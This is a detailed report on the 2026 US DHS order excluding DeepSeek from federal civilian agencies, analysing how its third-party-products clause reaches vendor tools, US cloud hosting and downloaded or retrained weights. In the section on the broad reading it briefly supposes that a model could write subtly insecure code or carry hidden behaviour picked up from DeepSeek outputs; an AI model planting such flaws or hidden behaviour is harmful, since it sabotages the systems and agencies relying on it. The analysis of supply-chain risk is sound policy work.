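# How the 2026 US federal ban on DeepSeek applies to third-party products built on its models

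## The order, the law behind it and the ways DeepSeek's models reach users

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issued Exclusion and Removal Order #2026-01 against DeepSeek, a Chinese company that develops artificial intelligence models. The order bars federal civilian agencies, such as the Treasury and the State Department, from buying DeepSeek's products (exclusion) and requires them to take those products out of systems already in use (removal). DHS dated the order July 24, 2026, and made it public on October 19. The removal requirement also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", a phrase DHS did not define.

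The phrase matters more with DeepSeek than with most suppliers because DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to download, and companies outside China run them, retrain them and build them into their own software. An agency can therefore end up using a DeepSeek model without ever dealing with DeepSeek.

### DeepSeek and the routes to its models

Liang Wenfeng, a co-founder of the hedge fund High-Flyer, set up Hangzhou DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence Co., Ltd. in 2023. The company develops large language models, programs that generate replies to text prompts. It drew worldwide attention in January 2025 with R1, a model that came close to the best American systems at a much lower reported cost. Johnson (2026), in *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, counts DeepSeek's models among the most popular and powerful Chinese models that anyone can download. Chen (2026), in *Homeland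 Security bans DeepSeek use in federal civilian agencies*, noted that the company released another model in mid-October 2026, a couple of days before the order became public. The timing probably means little, since DHS had issued the order months earlier.

Leading US developers keep the weights of their strongest models to themselves. Weights are the numbers that a model learned in training, and whoever has them, along with enough computing power, can run the model or train it further. DeepSeek publishes its weights, which makes its models "open-weight". As a result, a prompt can reach a DeepSeek model in five ways:

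| Route | Who runs the model | Where the prompt goes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's app or website | DeepSeek | DeepSeek's servers in China |
| DeepSeek's API | DeepSeek | DeepSeek's servers in China, by way of the customer's software |
| A US host | A US cloud or AI company | The host's servers |
| Weights run in-house | The user's own organisation | The organisation's own machines |
| A vendor's product with a model inside | The vendor, a host or DeepSeek | Wherever the vendor has arranged |

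The app and the API (application programming interface) both send prompts to DeepSeek. App users create an account, type a prompt and read the reply. The API gives software access to the same models. A developer obtains a key, and the developer's program uses it to send prompts over the internet and receive text back. People who use that program may not see any mention of DeepSeek.

A US host downloads the weights, loads them onto its own servers and rents out access. Microsoft and Amazon both added R1 to their cloud catalogues within weeks of its release. For the customer this works much like DeepSeek's API, except that a different company runs the model. An organisation can also run the weights itself, with no outside company involved. The full R1 has 671 billion weights and needs a server with several high-end processors, but DeepSeek released much smaller models alongside it, some of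 which run on a laptop. A single employee can install one of those without buying anything.

DeepSeek's models are hardest to detect from outside when they reach users through another vendor's product. A company that sells a coding assistant, a search tool or help-desk software can call DeepSeek's API, rent one of its models from a US host or ship the weights with its own code. The search company Perplexity, for instance, offered R1 in its product in early 2025 and ran the model on American and European servers. A vendor can also switch models without changing how the product looks to users.

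### The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act

DHS issued the order under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA, 41 U.S.C. §§ 1321–1328). The act grew out of a 2017 DHS directive barring agencies from using products of the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky, according to Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG*. Congress replaced such one-off measures with a standing procedure. The procedure is meant to reduce the risk that someone will spy on the government through a supplier's technology, or block, disrupt or manipulate the technology or its data, according to Mondaq's *First FASC Order Could Broadly Impact ICT Supply Chains*.

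The procedure begins with the Federal Acquisition Security Council (FASC), an interagency body chaired by an official from the Office of Management and Budget. Its other members come from DHS, the General Services Administration, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and the Departments of Defense, Justice and Commerce. Anyone inside or outside the federal government can refer a supplier or product to the council, which then reviews public and non-public information about it, according to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025).

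If the council finds the risk serious enough, it recommends exclusion, removal or both. Under section 1323, it has to identify the company or product, state the scope of the proposed order and summarise its grounds. It also has to explain which less intrusive measures it considered and why they would not have reduced the risk.

The council must then notify the company of the recommendation and the criteria behind it, and share the underlying information as far as national security and law enforcement interests allow. The company has 30 days from receiving the notice to submit information and arguments against the recommendation. The notice stays confidential until an order has been issued and the company notified of it, so outsiders normally cannot tell that a case is under way. Public accounts of the DeepSeek order contain no information on whether DeepSeek responded to its notice.

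The council itself cannot ban anything. Its recommendation, with any reply from the company, goes to three officials, each of whom may issue an order for a different part of the government:

- The Secretary of Homeland Security decides for civilian agencies.
- The Secretary of Defense decides for the Defense Department and for national security systems, which include most classified networks.
- The Director of National Intelligence decides for the intelligence agencies and for systems that hold sensitive compartmented information, a category of tightly restricted intelligence material.

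An official who issues an order must notify the company and Congress and review the order at least once a year. EconoTimes' *DHS Files DeepSeek Order Notice 87 Days After Its Listed Release Date* (2026) reports that the DeepSeek order calls for the DHS secretary to first review it within one year but sets no exact date.

After that, the company's main recourse is to petition the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit within 60 days of receiving notice of the order. In section 1327, Congress ruled out almost every other challenge, including the bid protests that contractors normally use. The judges can strike the order down if the official acted arbitrarily, violated the Constitution, exceeded the powers granted by the act or skipped a required procedure. They can also do so if the record, together with any classified evidence the government submits, does not substantially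 support the order.

The one well-known precedent when DHS acted was a 2025 order by the Director of National Intelligence that excluded Acronis AG, a Swiss software company, from intelligence community purchasing. Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025) reports that the order took effect on July 11, 2025, but that the director's office did not publish it until September 18. The public entry for Acronis, which Mondaq's *Off the Supply Chain* reproduces, gives as the basis only "information" that the government had relayed to the company in its notice, whereas DHS disclosed much more about DeepSeek.

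### How the order came about

Governments in the United States began restricting DeepSeek within weeks of R1's release. By mid-February 2025, the executive branches of Texas, New York and Virginia had acted, and legislators in Georgia and Kansas had introduced bills, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). Virginia's executive order was fairly typical in focusing on devices and networks. It barred state employees from downloading or using DeepSeek's AI on state-issued devices, applied the same rule to contractors on state equipment, and banned its use on the state's wireless networks.

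Federal agencies at first decided for themselves whether to block DeepSeek. Johnson reports that the Department of Commerce confirmed in 2025 that it had done so. In December 2025 Congress passed a law barring the use of DeepSeek in the intelligence agencies' national security systems, according to a TechCrunch report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). Civilian agencies still had no common rule.

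Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin issued the order in the summer of 2026, with a copy to Russell Vought, the director of the Office of Management and Budget. DHS did not publish it at the time. On October 19, the department filed a notice for public inspection, where the Office of the Federal Register posts documents before publishing them. The Federal Register published the notice on October 20 as document 2026-21447. DHS General Counsel James H. Percival II signed the notice, which has the order as its appendix.

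Accounts differ on when Mullin acted. The signed appendix bears an "Original Release Date" of July 24, 87 days before the public filing, but Johnson writes that the notice includes a letter from Mullin ordering the exclusion on June 26. EconoTimes compared the two dates and found nothing in the order to explain the difference. July 24 has the better support because Bot Mutiny and The Dispute Index's *DHS DeepSeek federal ban and China's response* (2026) also take it from the signed text. Mullin may have signed or sent something in June that DHS formally released a month later.

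The discrepancy matters somewhat in practice because the order took effect on issuance, and agencies had 60 days from then to request an exception. That period ended on September 22 if the order was issued on July 24, or on August 25 if it was issued on June 26. Either way, it ended well before the public, or any vendor relying on public sources, could have read the order.

### Whom the order binds

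The order binds federal civilian agencies. Woollacott (2026), in *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, gives the Treasury, State and Justice Departments as examples and also lists prime contractors and subcontractors. However, DHS addressed its instructions to the agencies, and contractors' duties come from clauses in their contracts.

The order's limits follow from how Congress divided the power to issue such orders. DHS excluded national security systems and compartmented information systems, including those that civilian agencies operate. For example, the order may not cover a classified network at the State Department, even though it covers the department's ordinary office systems. It also doesn't cover the Defense Department, where only the Secretary of Defense can issue a FASCSA order. Other rules determine whether DeepSeek is permitted on any of these systems.

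The order does not stop private companies from using DeepSeek's models in their own business, or members of the public from using them. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, also notes that private computers and personal use are unaffected.

### The reasons DHS gave

DHS set out its reasons in the appended order, under the heading "Summary of Risks from Source". A reader who stops at the notice in front of it can miss them, so any report that the department gave no reasons is mistaken. Mullin wrote that DeepSeek's models present "multiple threat vectors" to civilian agencies' systems. Bot Mutiny and Woollacott between them report the following:

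- DeepSeek is a private company in the People's Republic of China and has its servers there. Chinese law gives the government's cyber and intelligence services broad authority to get into private companies' infrastructure.
- When someone creates an account on a service that DeepSeek hosts, the company collects personally identifiable information. It may also track users and "digitally fingerprint" them, that is, recognise a person's device by its technical traits.
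- People have to give the model information in order to use it. If government employees or vendors do so, their prompts may carry sensitive data to China.
- Such data, alone or in combination with public data, could yield useful intelligence about Americans or government programs.
- The models themselves may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities.
- Security researchers found several critical vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app.

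In footnotes, DHS cited DeepSeek's privacy policy, a House select committee report and an analysis of the iPhone app by the mobile security company NowSecure, among other sources. DHS described risks but did not report a confirmed breach, according to EconoTimes. Most of those risks concern data that reaches DeepSeek's own servers or app, so it is unclear how far they extend to a model running on an American company's machines.

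This list omits a well-known accusation by US developers and officials that DeepSeek trained its models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation. On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is part of DHS, repeated the accusation in a joint advisory against DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies. Bot Mutiny points out that DHS did not cite the advisory in the order, but the order came out more than six weeks before the advisory.

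### Responses and possible litigation

At a briefing on October 20, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that China opposed "overstretching the concept of national security" and politicising trade and technology, and that it would protect the lawful rights and interests of its companies. The Dispute Index notes that Mao was speaking for the ministry, not for DeepSeek.

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee whose report DHS cited, welcomed the order and used it to promote his No Adversarial AI Act. The bill would ban the use in federal systems of AI models from all "foreign adversary" countries, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). DHS named only DeepSeek, although US officials and companies have made similar accusations against other Chinese developers, including Moonshot AI and Alibaba.

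As of early December 2026, DeepSeek was not known to have replied publicly or petitioned the D.C. Circuit. It has 60 days from DHS's notice to file a petition, but public accounts of the order do not give the date of that notice. If DHS sent it on July 24, the deadline passed on September 22. If DeepSeek received notice only with the public filing on October 19, the deadline is December 18.

A petition would go before the D.C. Circuit, which has sided with the government in a roughly comparable dispute. Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* reports that in September 2026 a divided panel held that the Pentagon was justified in citing national security to exclude the American developer Anthropic's Claude models from its supply chain. However, that dispute did not involve Chinese servers or Chinese law.

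## What the order says about third-party products

The DHS order gave civilian agencies two instructions, one about buying and one about systems already in use. Other companies' products appear only in the second, in the phrase "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". News outlets have paraphrased it in ways that would cover very different sets of products. SecurityWeek's *China Defends DeepSeek After US Ban of Its AI From Government Systems* (2026), an Associated Press story, dropped "implementations" and described products "developed using DeepSeek". Udinmwen and The Dispute Index wrote of "third-party implementations", which sounds more like copies of DeepSeek's models that other companies run.

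### The exclusion and removal clauses

Bot Mutiny quotes the order at the greatest length. Under the exclusion clause, agencies must keep DeepSeek, its affiliated entities and their products out of procurement, "effective immediately after issuance of this Order". DHS applied the clause to approved product lists, service providers' equipment lists and e-commerce markets, so an agency cannot order a DeepSeek product from a reseller's catalogue either.

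The removal clause requires agencies to remove the products of DeepSeek and its affiliates, along with the third-party products, from their systems "immediately after the issuance of the Order, or seek an Exception".

EconoTimes also reports that the purchase ban covers information technology developed by DeepSeek and its affiliates, and that only the removal clause covers third-party products. However, *DHS Order Extends DeepSeek Restrictions to Third-Party Products* (2026), which EconoTimes published a few hours earlier, merged the two clauses, as if DHS had also barred agencies from buying third-party products. The difference is probably real, because the account that quotes the two clauses separately also distinguishes what they cover.

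The words "developed by" could still bring some third-party sales under the exclusion clause. A US company that rents out R1 is selling access to a model that DeepSeek developed. The company could answer that it is selling the agency its own service and that DeepSeek has no part in the sale. EconoTimes reports that DeepSeek released R1's model and code under the MIT license. That license lets anyone copy, change and sell the software, but DeepSeek is still the developer of the original model.

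If an agency downloads the weights and runs them on its own machines, no third party has supplied a product, so the removal clause applies only if the weights themselves are a DeepSeek product. They very likely are, because otherwise an agency could keep a copy of R1 that its own staff had installed, even if it had to remove an identical copy from a vendor.

### Whether an agency could buy a product that it must remove

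Read literally, the two clauses leave a gap. If a vendor's search tool runs a DeepSeek model and falls under the third-party phrase, an agency that already has the tool must remove it. But the exclusion clause does not mention such tools, so another agency could apparently buy one.

A vendor could reasonably argue that DHS meant to allow this. When drafters include a phrase in one provision and leave it out of the next, courts usually presume that they did so on purpose. The Supreme Court applied that presumption to a statute in *Russello v. United States* (1983), and the same reasoning could extend to an order. DHS could also have written a wider exclusion clause, because FASCSA allows an order to exclude particular products as well as companies. It may have decided against one because officials can remove a named company from a purchasing list, but they had no public list of products built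 on DeepSeek's models. A purchase ban on those products would also have reduced vendors' sales without giving them the notice and 30 days to reply that DeepSeek was due.

The first argument against this reading is that DHS is unlikely to have intended either of its possible results. If the duty to remove products continues after the first round of removals, an agency that bought the search tool would have to remove it at once. If the duty covers only products in place when DHS issued the order, an agency could buy the tool a day later and keep it indefinitely, which is even stranger.

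DHS may also have worded the two clauses differently without meaning to permit anything. The National Law Review describes exclusion orders as shutting specific suppliers out of procurement and removal orders as taking products out of information systems, which could explain why one clause names the supplier and the other lists the products. The standard contract clause on FASCSA orders also stops contractors from providing or using a prohibited covered article in their contract work, as PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins* explains. A vendor might therefore be unable to sell the tool even if the agency were free to buy it.

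On balance, the case against buying is stronger, and a cautious purchasing officer would assume that the agency cannot buy anything it must remove. The gap could still matter in a dispute over a rejected bid. A vendor would have its best chance if its only connection with DeepSeek were that its programmers used a DeepSeek model as a tool, because the product would contain nothing that DeepSeek developed.

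### What "implementations" and "developed using" can mean

In computing, an implementation is usually working software that carries out a design. "DeepSeek implementations" could mean implementations *by* the company or implementations *of* its technology, and that leaves at least four possibilities:

- DeepSeek's own app and API.
- Any running copy of a DeepSeek model, whoever operates it.
- The work of fitting a DeepSeek model into another product, in the sense in which a company "implements" a new payroll system.
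- Code that carries out methods DeepSeek has published.

The last possibility would greatly extend the order's reach. In 2024 DeepSeek described a training method called group relative policy optimization, and developers elsewhere have since added it to widely used training software. If that software counts as a DeepSeek implementation, then American models trained with it were "developed using" one, even if they never contained DeepSeek's weights. DHS almost certainly did not want agencies to remove those models, but the phrase alone does not exclude them.

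"Developed using" is just as vague. Software vendors may say they developed a product using a component that stays inside it, such as a database, or using a tool that does not, such as a text editor. A DeepSeek model can be either. Vendors can also distill it into a new model, which contains none of DeepSeek's weights even though DeepSeek's model shaped its behavior.

The word "developed" also raises a problem of timing. It describes how a vendor made a product, while most of the risks that DHS listed arise when someone uses it. A vendor might have built a help-desk program in 2022, before DeepSeek existed, and connected it to DeepSeek's API in 2025. Calling that program "developed using" DeepSeek is a little awkward, although it sends prompts to China. Another vendor might have tested a prototype with R1 and switched to an American model before release. That vendor did develop its product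 using DeepSeek, but the product would contain nothing from DeepSeek for an agency to remove.

### The lack of an official definition

Johnson asked CISA and DHS for more details when the notice appeared, and his article includes no answer from either. As of early December 2026, neither CISA, DHS, nor the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) was known to have published a definition of the phrase.

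Agencies may know more than the public does. DHS could have sent them private instructions in the months before it published the order. CISA may also have had to interpret the phrase when deciding on exception requests, since an agency needs an exception only for a product the order covers. However, EconoTimes found nothing in the public documents to show whether any agency had requested one.

The drafting history is not public either. According to Mayer Brown (2025), the FASC does not publish its recommendations, and the official who receives one may adopt, modify or decline it. Either the council or DHS could therefore have written the third-party phrase. The difference would matter in court, because if DHS added the phrase, the council may never have considered whether something less intrusive than removing third-party products would be enough.

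### Three possible readings

There are three main readings, labelled here as narrow, middle and broad. They are based on the text, DHS's stated reasons and the statute. DHS has not adopted or proposed any of them.

| Reading | A third-party product is covered if |
|---|---|
| Narrow | it connects to DeepSeek's own service |
| Middle | it runs DeepSeek weights, or weights trained from them, on anyone's computers |
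| Broad | DeepSeek's models, outputs or code helped to make it |

Each reading also covers the products that the one above it covers. For example, a product that calls DeepSeek's API depends on DeepSeek weights running on DeepSeek's servers, so all three readings cover it.

**The narrow reading** fits DHS's reasons better than it fits the order's wording, because most of those reasons concern data that reaches DeepSeek. The order's interim precautions have the same emphasis. Mullin encouraged agencies that are still removing DeepSeek products to monitor traffic in and out of their networks, add logging and controls on data exfiltration (the unauthorised transfer of data out of a system), and flag anomalous activity. These steps are mainly useful against software that contacts an outside party. The narrow reading also fits the duty to consider less intrusive measures, because blocking connections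 to DeepSeek is an obvious one.

The text is harder to square with the narrow reading. In the risks section, DHS referred specifically to DeepSeek-hosted instances, so it had a term for DeepSeek's own service but used a different one in the removal clause. The Dispute Index also notes that the order's scope is broader than its discussion of hosted instances. It would also be odd if a vendor could install all of R1 on a Treasury server as part of its product and the third-party phrase did not require the Treasury to remove it, even though DHS warned that the models themselves may contain malware.

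**The middle reading** takes the words in their most ordinary technical sense. An engineer who mentioned a company's "DeepSeek implementation" would probably mean the copy of the model the company had set up, and a product developed using it would contain that copy or run on it. The warning about malware and other vulnerabilities supports this reading, because a flaw in the weights would be in every copy.

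The statute also supports applying the order to third-party products. FASCSA's definition of a covered article includes software and services that contain "embedded or incidental information technology", so Congress expected orders to cover one company's technology inside another's product. Moolenaar's statement for the Select Committee on the CCP adds a little political evidence. He called DeepSeek "a dangerous AI model", which suggests that he was concerned about more than a data connection to China, although he did not write the order.

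The middle reading is hard to apply to models that developers derive from DeepSeek's. A company can download R1 and retrain it for months, and the order sets no point at which the result stops being a DeepSeek model. The reading produces a more serious inconsistency with distillation. Alongside R1, DeepSeek released six smaller models made by training models from Alibaba and Meta on R1's outputs. Those six are DeepSeek products because DeepSeek developed them. If an American company trained the same Meta model on the same outputs, it would get nearly the same result, but none of its model's weights would descend from DeepSeek's. Under the middle reading, an agency would have to remove DeepSeek's version but could keep the American company's.

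It is also unclear how much of a product an agency would have to remove. Many AI services offer a choice of models, and DeepSeek's may be one of a dozen. DHS wrote of removing "products and services", which taken literally could mean the whole service. Switching off the DeepSeek option would address the risk just as well, provided the vendor could show it was off.

**The broad reading** best fits the literal meaning of "developed using". A programmer who asks a DeepSeek model to write part of a product has used the model to develop that product. The Associated Press's shorter version of the phrase also fits this reading, although a news summary is poor evidence of what DHS meant.

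The broad reading also has some support in the statute. FASCSA defines supply chain risk to include the risk that someone will "maliciously introduce unwanted function" into a product or manipulate its design or production. A model that wrote subtly insecure code could pose this risk without running on a government computer. A model trained on DeepSeek's outputs could pose the same risk if it had picked up hidden behavior from them.

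But hardly anyone could comply with it. Code does not normally carry a record of which model helped write it, and a large program may include open-source components by thousands of contributors the vendor has never met. Few vendors could honestly certify that none of them had used DeepSeek. An agency that followed this reading might have to remove much of its software or request exceptions for products in which it had found no trace of DeepSeek. DHS also did not mention insecure generated code or distilled models among its reasons. If it had meant to impose such a burden, it would probably have given some explanation and more time than "immediately".

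There is also a question of fairness. A vendor that the council had not named would have had no notice or chance to respond, and the more remote its connection with DeepSeek, the less reason it would have to suspect that an order about a Chinese company covered its product. This objection also applies to the middle reading, but with less force, because a vendor that ships a DeepSeek model at least knows it is doing so.

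The middle reading is the best of the three because it gives the third-party phrase a natural meaning, it matches at least one of the stated risks, and agencies and vendors could apply it. The narrow reading would be a reasonable fallback if DHS said it was concerned only with data going to China. Agencies would need a clear statement from DHS before they could sensibly act on the broad reading.

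### How earlier bans handled the same problem

Officials and legislators had dealt with embedded technology several times before 2026, usually with more precisely worded bans. The table applies each earlier wording to DeepSeek by substituting its name for the original company's.

| Measure | Test for what is banned | DeepSeek's own app | Vendor's product running DeepSeek weights | Software written with DeepSeek's help |
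|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky directive, 2017 | The company's branded products | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Kaspersky statute, 2017 | Developed or provided by the company "in whole or in part" | Covered | Covered | Probably not covered |
| Huawei and ZTE rule, 2018 | Uses the company's technology as a "substantial or essential component" | Covered | Covered if the product needs the model | Not covered |
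| Acronis order, 2025 | Produced or provided by the company | Covered | Unclear | Not covered |
| Defense provision, December 2025 | AI that the company developed | Covered | Probably covered | Probably not covered |
| Intelligence provision, December 2025, and S. 765 | The company's application and its successors | Covered | Probably not covered | Not covered |
| DeepSeek order, 2026 | Third-party products "developed using DeepSeek implementations" | Covered as a DeepSeek product | Covered on the middle and broad readings | Covered on the broad reading only |

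The Kaspersky case is the closest precedent because DHS itself wrote the first ban. In September 2017 the department directed civilian agencies to find and remove "Kaspersky-branded products". DHS stated in the directive that it was not addressing Kaspersky code embedded in other companies' products. Antivirus companies often license their scanning engines to other vendors, so the directive left out a real group of products. DHS also invited responses from Kaspersky and any other company whose commercial interests the directive would directly affect.

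If DHS had copied that approach in 2026, agencies would have had to remove DeepSeek's own products but could have kept other vendors' products that contain a DeepSeek model. The department knew how to exclude embedded technology and did the opposite this time, which is some evidence against the narrow reading, though different officials drafted the two documents nine years apart.

In December 2017, Congress went further than the directive. Section 1634 of that year's defense authorization act barred the whole federal government from using hardware, software or services that Kaspersky had developed or provided "in whole or in part". The purchasing rules that implemented the ban covered products that included Kaspersky software and products with components that used it. Applied to DeepSeek, the same language would have covered most products that run its weights, since DeepSeek developed part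 of them. It would probably not have covered code that an American programmer wrote with a DeepSeek model's help, because people would ordinarily call the programmer the developer of that code.

The Kaspersky statute covers a product if the company developed any part of it. DHS instead asked agencies to determine what a vendor had used to develop its product. An investigator can often identify who made a component by examining the product, but to find out what the vendor used during development, an agency has to rely on the vendor's records and honesty.

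Congress tried another approach in 2018 with section 889 of the next defense authorization act, which dealt with Huawei, ZTE and three other Chinese equipment makers. It barred agencies from buying any equipment, system or service that uses the companies' covered technology as a "substantial or essential component", or as critical technology. The purchasing rules define such a component as one necessary for the product's proper function or performance. Applied to DeepSeek, this test would have covered a chatbot that cannot answer without R1. A large office suite with one optional DeepSeek feature would be harder to classify, because only that feature needs the model.

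Section 889 also exempts Chinese telecommunications equipment that cannot route or redirect users' data traffic and cannot give visibility into the data it handles. A comparable exception for DeepSeek could have let agencies keep a model that an American host had cut off from outside networks. It would have needed different wording, because a language model has to process the text users give it, even when it cannot send that text anywhere.

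Both kinds of rule are still in force. In a notice on its own purchasing rules, DHS explains that a rewrite of the FAR has gathered the definitions for bans of this kind in section 40.201. The definitions there that matter for FASCSA are general ones, such as "covered article", and do not clarify what "implementations" means.

The 2025 Acronis order applied to all products and services "produced or provided by" Acronis and its affiliates, according to Inside Government Contracts, and Morgan Lewis reports that it designated all of them as covered articles. Neither describes a separate category for other vendors' products that Acronis technology had helped to make. The same wording in the DeepSeek order would clearly have covered the app and the API. Whether it covered a US host's service would have been debatable, since DeepSeek produced the model but the host provides the service. The Acronis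 order was the FASCSA order that DHS could most easily have copied, but the DeepSeek order adds a third-party phrase, which suggests that the government wanted to cover more than DeepSeek's own sales.

The measures that name DeepSeek differ in what they cover. In the defense authorization act of December 2025, Congress told the Defense Department to exclude AI developed by DeepSeek, by the hedge fund High-Flyer and by certain other foreign companies. That test applies wherever the model runs, so it probably covers DeepSeek weights on an American server. The same act's provision for the intelligence agencies' national security systems is closer to a ban on an app and resembles Senate bill S. 765.

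S. 765, introduced in 2025, would apply to executive agencies generally. It covers "the DeepSeek application" and any successor application or service from High-Flyer or a company that High-Flyer owns, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*. This definition follows the 2022 law that removed TikTok from government devices, which uses nearly the same wording but names ByteDance instead of High-Flyer. The wording suits a video app controlled by one company, but it fits DeepSeek badly because anyone can run the company's models without the app. If DHS had used it, agencies would have had to delete the app and probably block the API, but a vendor could have kept running R1 from an American data center.

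The bill has one advantage over the order. It would give OMB 60 days to write standards and guidelines for removal, in consultation with CISA's director and other officials, and these could settle borderline cases. DHS instead told agencies to act immediately on a phrase it left them to interpret.

### What the Anthropic ruling suggests

The D.C. Circuit's September 2026 decision on the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic gives little support to vendors hoping that judges will read the third-party phrase narrowly. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* describes the decision as resting on a broad reading of FASCSA. However, the Pentagon had used a different power under the act (41 U.S.C. § 4713), which lets an agency exclude a supplier from its own purchases without a recommendation from the FASC. The case also concerned a company's own models, so the judges did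 not have to decide how far a ban on one developer extends to products that other companies sell.

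## Which products are covered: from DeepSeek's own service to software written with its help

All three readings cover a vendor's tool that sends prompts to DeepSeek, but only the broad reading covers a payroll program that a DeepSeek model helped write. Most products fall between these two, and their status depends on how the vendor made them and what they still contain from DeepSeek. The cases below run from the closest connection to DeepSeek to the most remote. They assume the agency already has the product, because only the removal clause mentions third-party products.

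### A vendor's tool that calls DeepSeek's API

Suppose an agency subscribes to a help-desk tool. When an employee types a question, the vendor's server adds instructions and perhaps some of the agency's documents, then sends all of it to DeepSeek's servers, where a model writes the reply. The tool relies on DeepSeek for its main function, even though the vendor's own code may contain nothing of DeepSeek's except a web address, a key and the name of a model.

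The agency has difficulty finding out that it has such a tool. If the tool runs on the vendor's servers, the agency's network carries traffic only to the vendor, so the agency cannot see the vendor's connection to China.

The status of such a tool can also change quickly. According to DeepSeek's API documentation, the service accepts requests in the format that OpenAI uses, so a vendor can switch between an American model and DeepSeek's by changing the address, key and model name. A vendor's truthful answer about which model it uses may therefore be out of date a month later.

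Some vendors let a routing service choose the host. OpenRouter, an American company, routes prompts among many hosts according to price, availability and the developer's settings. Its hosts for DeepSeek's models have included both DeepSeek itself and US companies. A vendor that never restricted the list of hosts may not know where a given prompt went. An agency would be wise to treat that vendor's product as one that calls DeepSeek's API until the vendor shows that it has blocked DeepSeek as a host.

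### DeepSeek models on a US cloud

Microsoft and Amazon both sold several DeepSeek models in mid-2026, shortly before or after DHS issued the order, and Microsoft had the wider range. Microsoft's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731* describes a model version dated July 31, a week after the order's release date. Microsoft was offering that version as a preview in August. The order was still unpublished at that point, so the timing does not suggest that Microsoft disregarded it. Microsoft's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro* describes a larger model in the same family, with a version date of April 23, and its *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes an older model. A Microsoft price list also includes R1, V3 and V3.1.

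Amazon Web Services rents out models through its Bedrock service. In June 2026, Bedrock's documentation page *DeepSeek* listed V3.2, V3.1 and R1, but not V4. Google and smaller American hosts such as Together AI and Fireworks AI also served DeepSeek models in 2025.

DeepSeek made the whole model in each case but takes no part in running it. Microsoft stresses the second point. It sells these models under the label "Direct from Azure", which it describes as involving "no third-party dependencies". It also announced a May 2025 update of R1 as a model that Azure would host and sell. But the catalogue page for V4 Flash names DeepSeek as the "model provider".

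Under the narrow reading, an agency could keep using a DeepSeek model hosted on Microsoft's or Amazon's hardware, because nothing connects to DeepSeek's service. Under the middle and broad readings it could not, even though the agency doesn't own the hardware. Federal information security law extends an agency's responsibilities to systems that a contractor operates on its behalf, so a rented model can be part of the agency's systems.

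An agency that rents the model directly also has to consider the rule on DeepSeek's own products, because a cloud catalogue with an entry for "DeepSeek-V4-Pro" looks much like the product lists that the exclusion clause covers. Few purchasing officers would want to rely on the host's argument that it is selling its own service.

A customer that rents a model directly from a host can be nearly certain which model it is using, because the model's name appears in the catalogue and on the bill. If a vendor rents the model and builds a product on it, only the vendor and the host see that name.

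A US cloud provider may run DeepSeek's models on servers outside the United States. AWS first offered V3.1 in Oregon, Tokyo, Mumbai, London and Stockholm, according to its *DeepSeek-V3.1 model now available fully managed in Amazon Bedrock* (2025). Customers can keep a request in one region, keep it within a wider area such as the United States, or let Bedrock send it to any supported commercial region worldwide, according to AWS's *Regional availability by models*. Not every model has all three options. Microsoft's price list has both regional and global versions of V3, but only global versions of the V4 models. None of the three readings of the ban depends on the server's location, but an agency that says its prompts stayed in the United States needs to know which option its vendor chose.

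#### Government regions

AWS and Microsoft run separate regions for government customers. AWS says its version, GovCloud, is physically and logically isolated from its other regions and that only US citizens administer it. GovCloud probably does not offer DeepSeek, though the evidence is incomplete. V3.1 launched in five AWS regions, none of them in GovCloud. When AWS added open-weight models to GovCloud in April 2026, it named models from OpenAI and NVIDIA, according to its *OpenAI GPT OSS and NVIDIA Nemotron Models Available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). AWS could have added DeepSeek at another time, so an agency should check the current regional list. Microsoft's catalogue and price list also don't establish whether its government cloud offers DeepSeek.

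An agency could not determine from the answer whether it has a DeepSeek model. Civilian agencies also use the ordinary commercial regions, and the AWS public-sector blog describes ways for GovCloud customers to reach models hosted outside GovCloud. A customer can also rent a plain server in a government region and load the weights onto it, and the model would then not appear in any catalogue.

### Weights that an agency runs itself

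An agency's employees or technical staff can download a DeepSeek model from a public site such as Hugging Face, the main repository for open models, and run it with free software. That copy is very likely a DeepSeek product itself, so the agency has to remove it however the third-party phrase is read.

The same reasoning applies to weights that a vendor installs on an agency's machines. The narrow reading would let the agency keep the vendor's surrounding software, but the agency would still have to delete the copy of R1 inside it, because DeepSeek developed the model and the agency would have it. The choice between the narrow and middle readings therefore matters most when the weights are on someone else's servers.

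Many downloaded copies differ from what DeepSeek released. People quantise a model, or round its weights so that each takes up less memory, to fit it onto smaller machines. In early 2025 the software company Unsloth published a version of R1 that took up 131 gigabytes, down from about 720. Nearly every number in that file differs from DeepSeek's original, but it would be hard to argue that rounding made it someone else's model.

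Ollama, a popular program for running models on personal computers, has used the name "deepseek-r1" for a family of models, and its default download has been one of the small distilled versions. An employee who reports having installed R1 may therefore have a retrained Alibaba model instead. The agency would still have to remove it, because DeepSeek released that model as well.

Once an agency has found the files, it can usually be confident about their status. Finding them is harder, because a free download leaves no purchase record.

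### Retrained versions such as R1 1776

In February 2025 Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided because of Chinese censorship. *Open-sourcing R1 1776* (2025) describes the method. Perplexity's experts identified about 300 censored topics, and the company built a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to find user prompts about them. It collected about 40,000 prompts in several languages, paired them with factual answers, and trained R1 further on the pairs.

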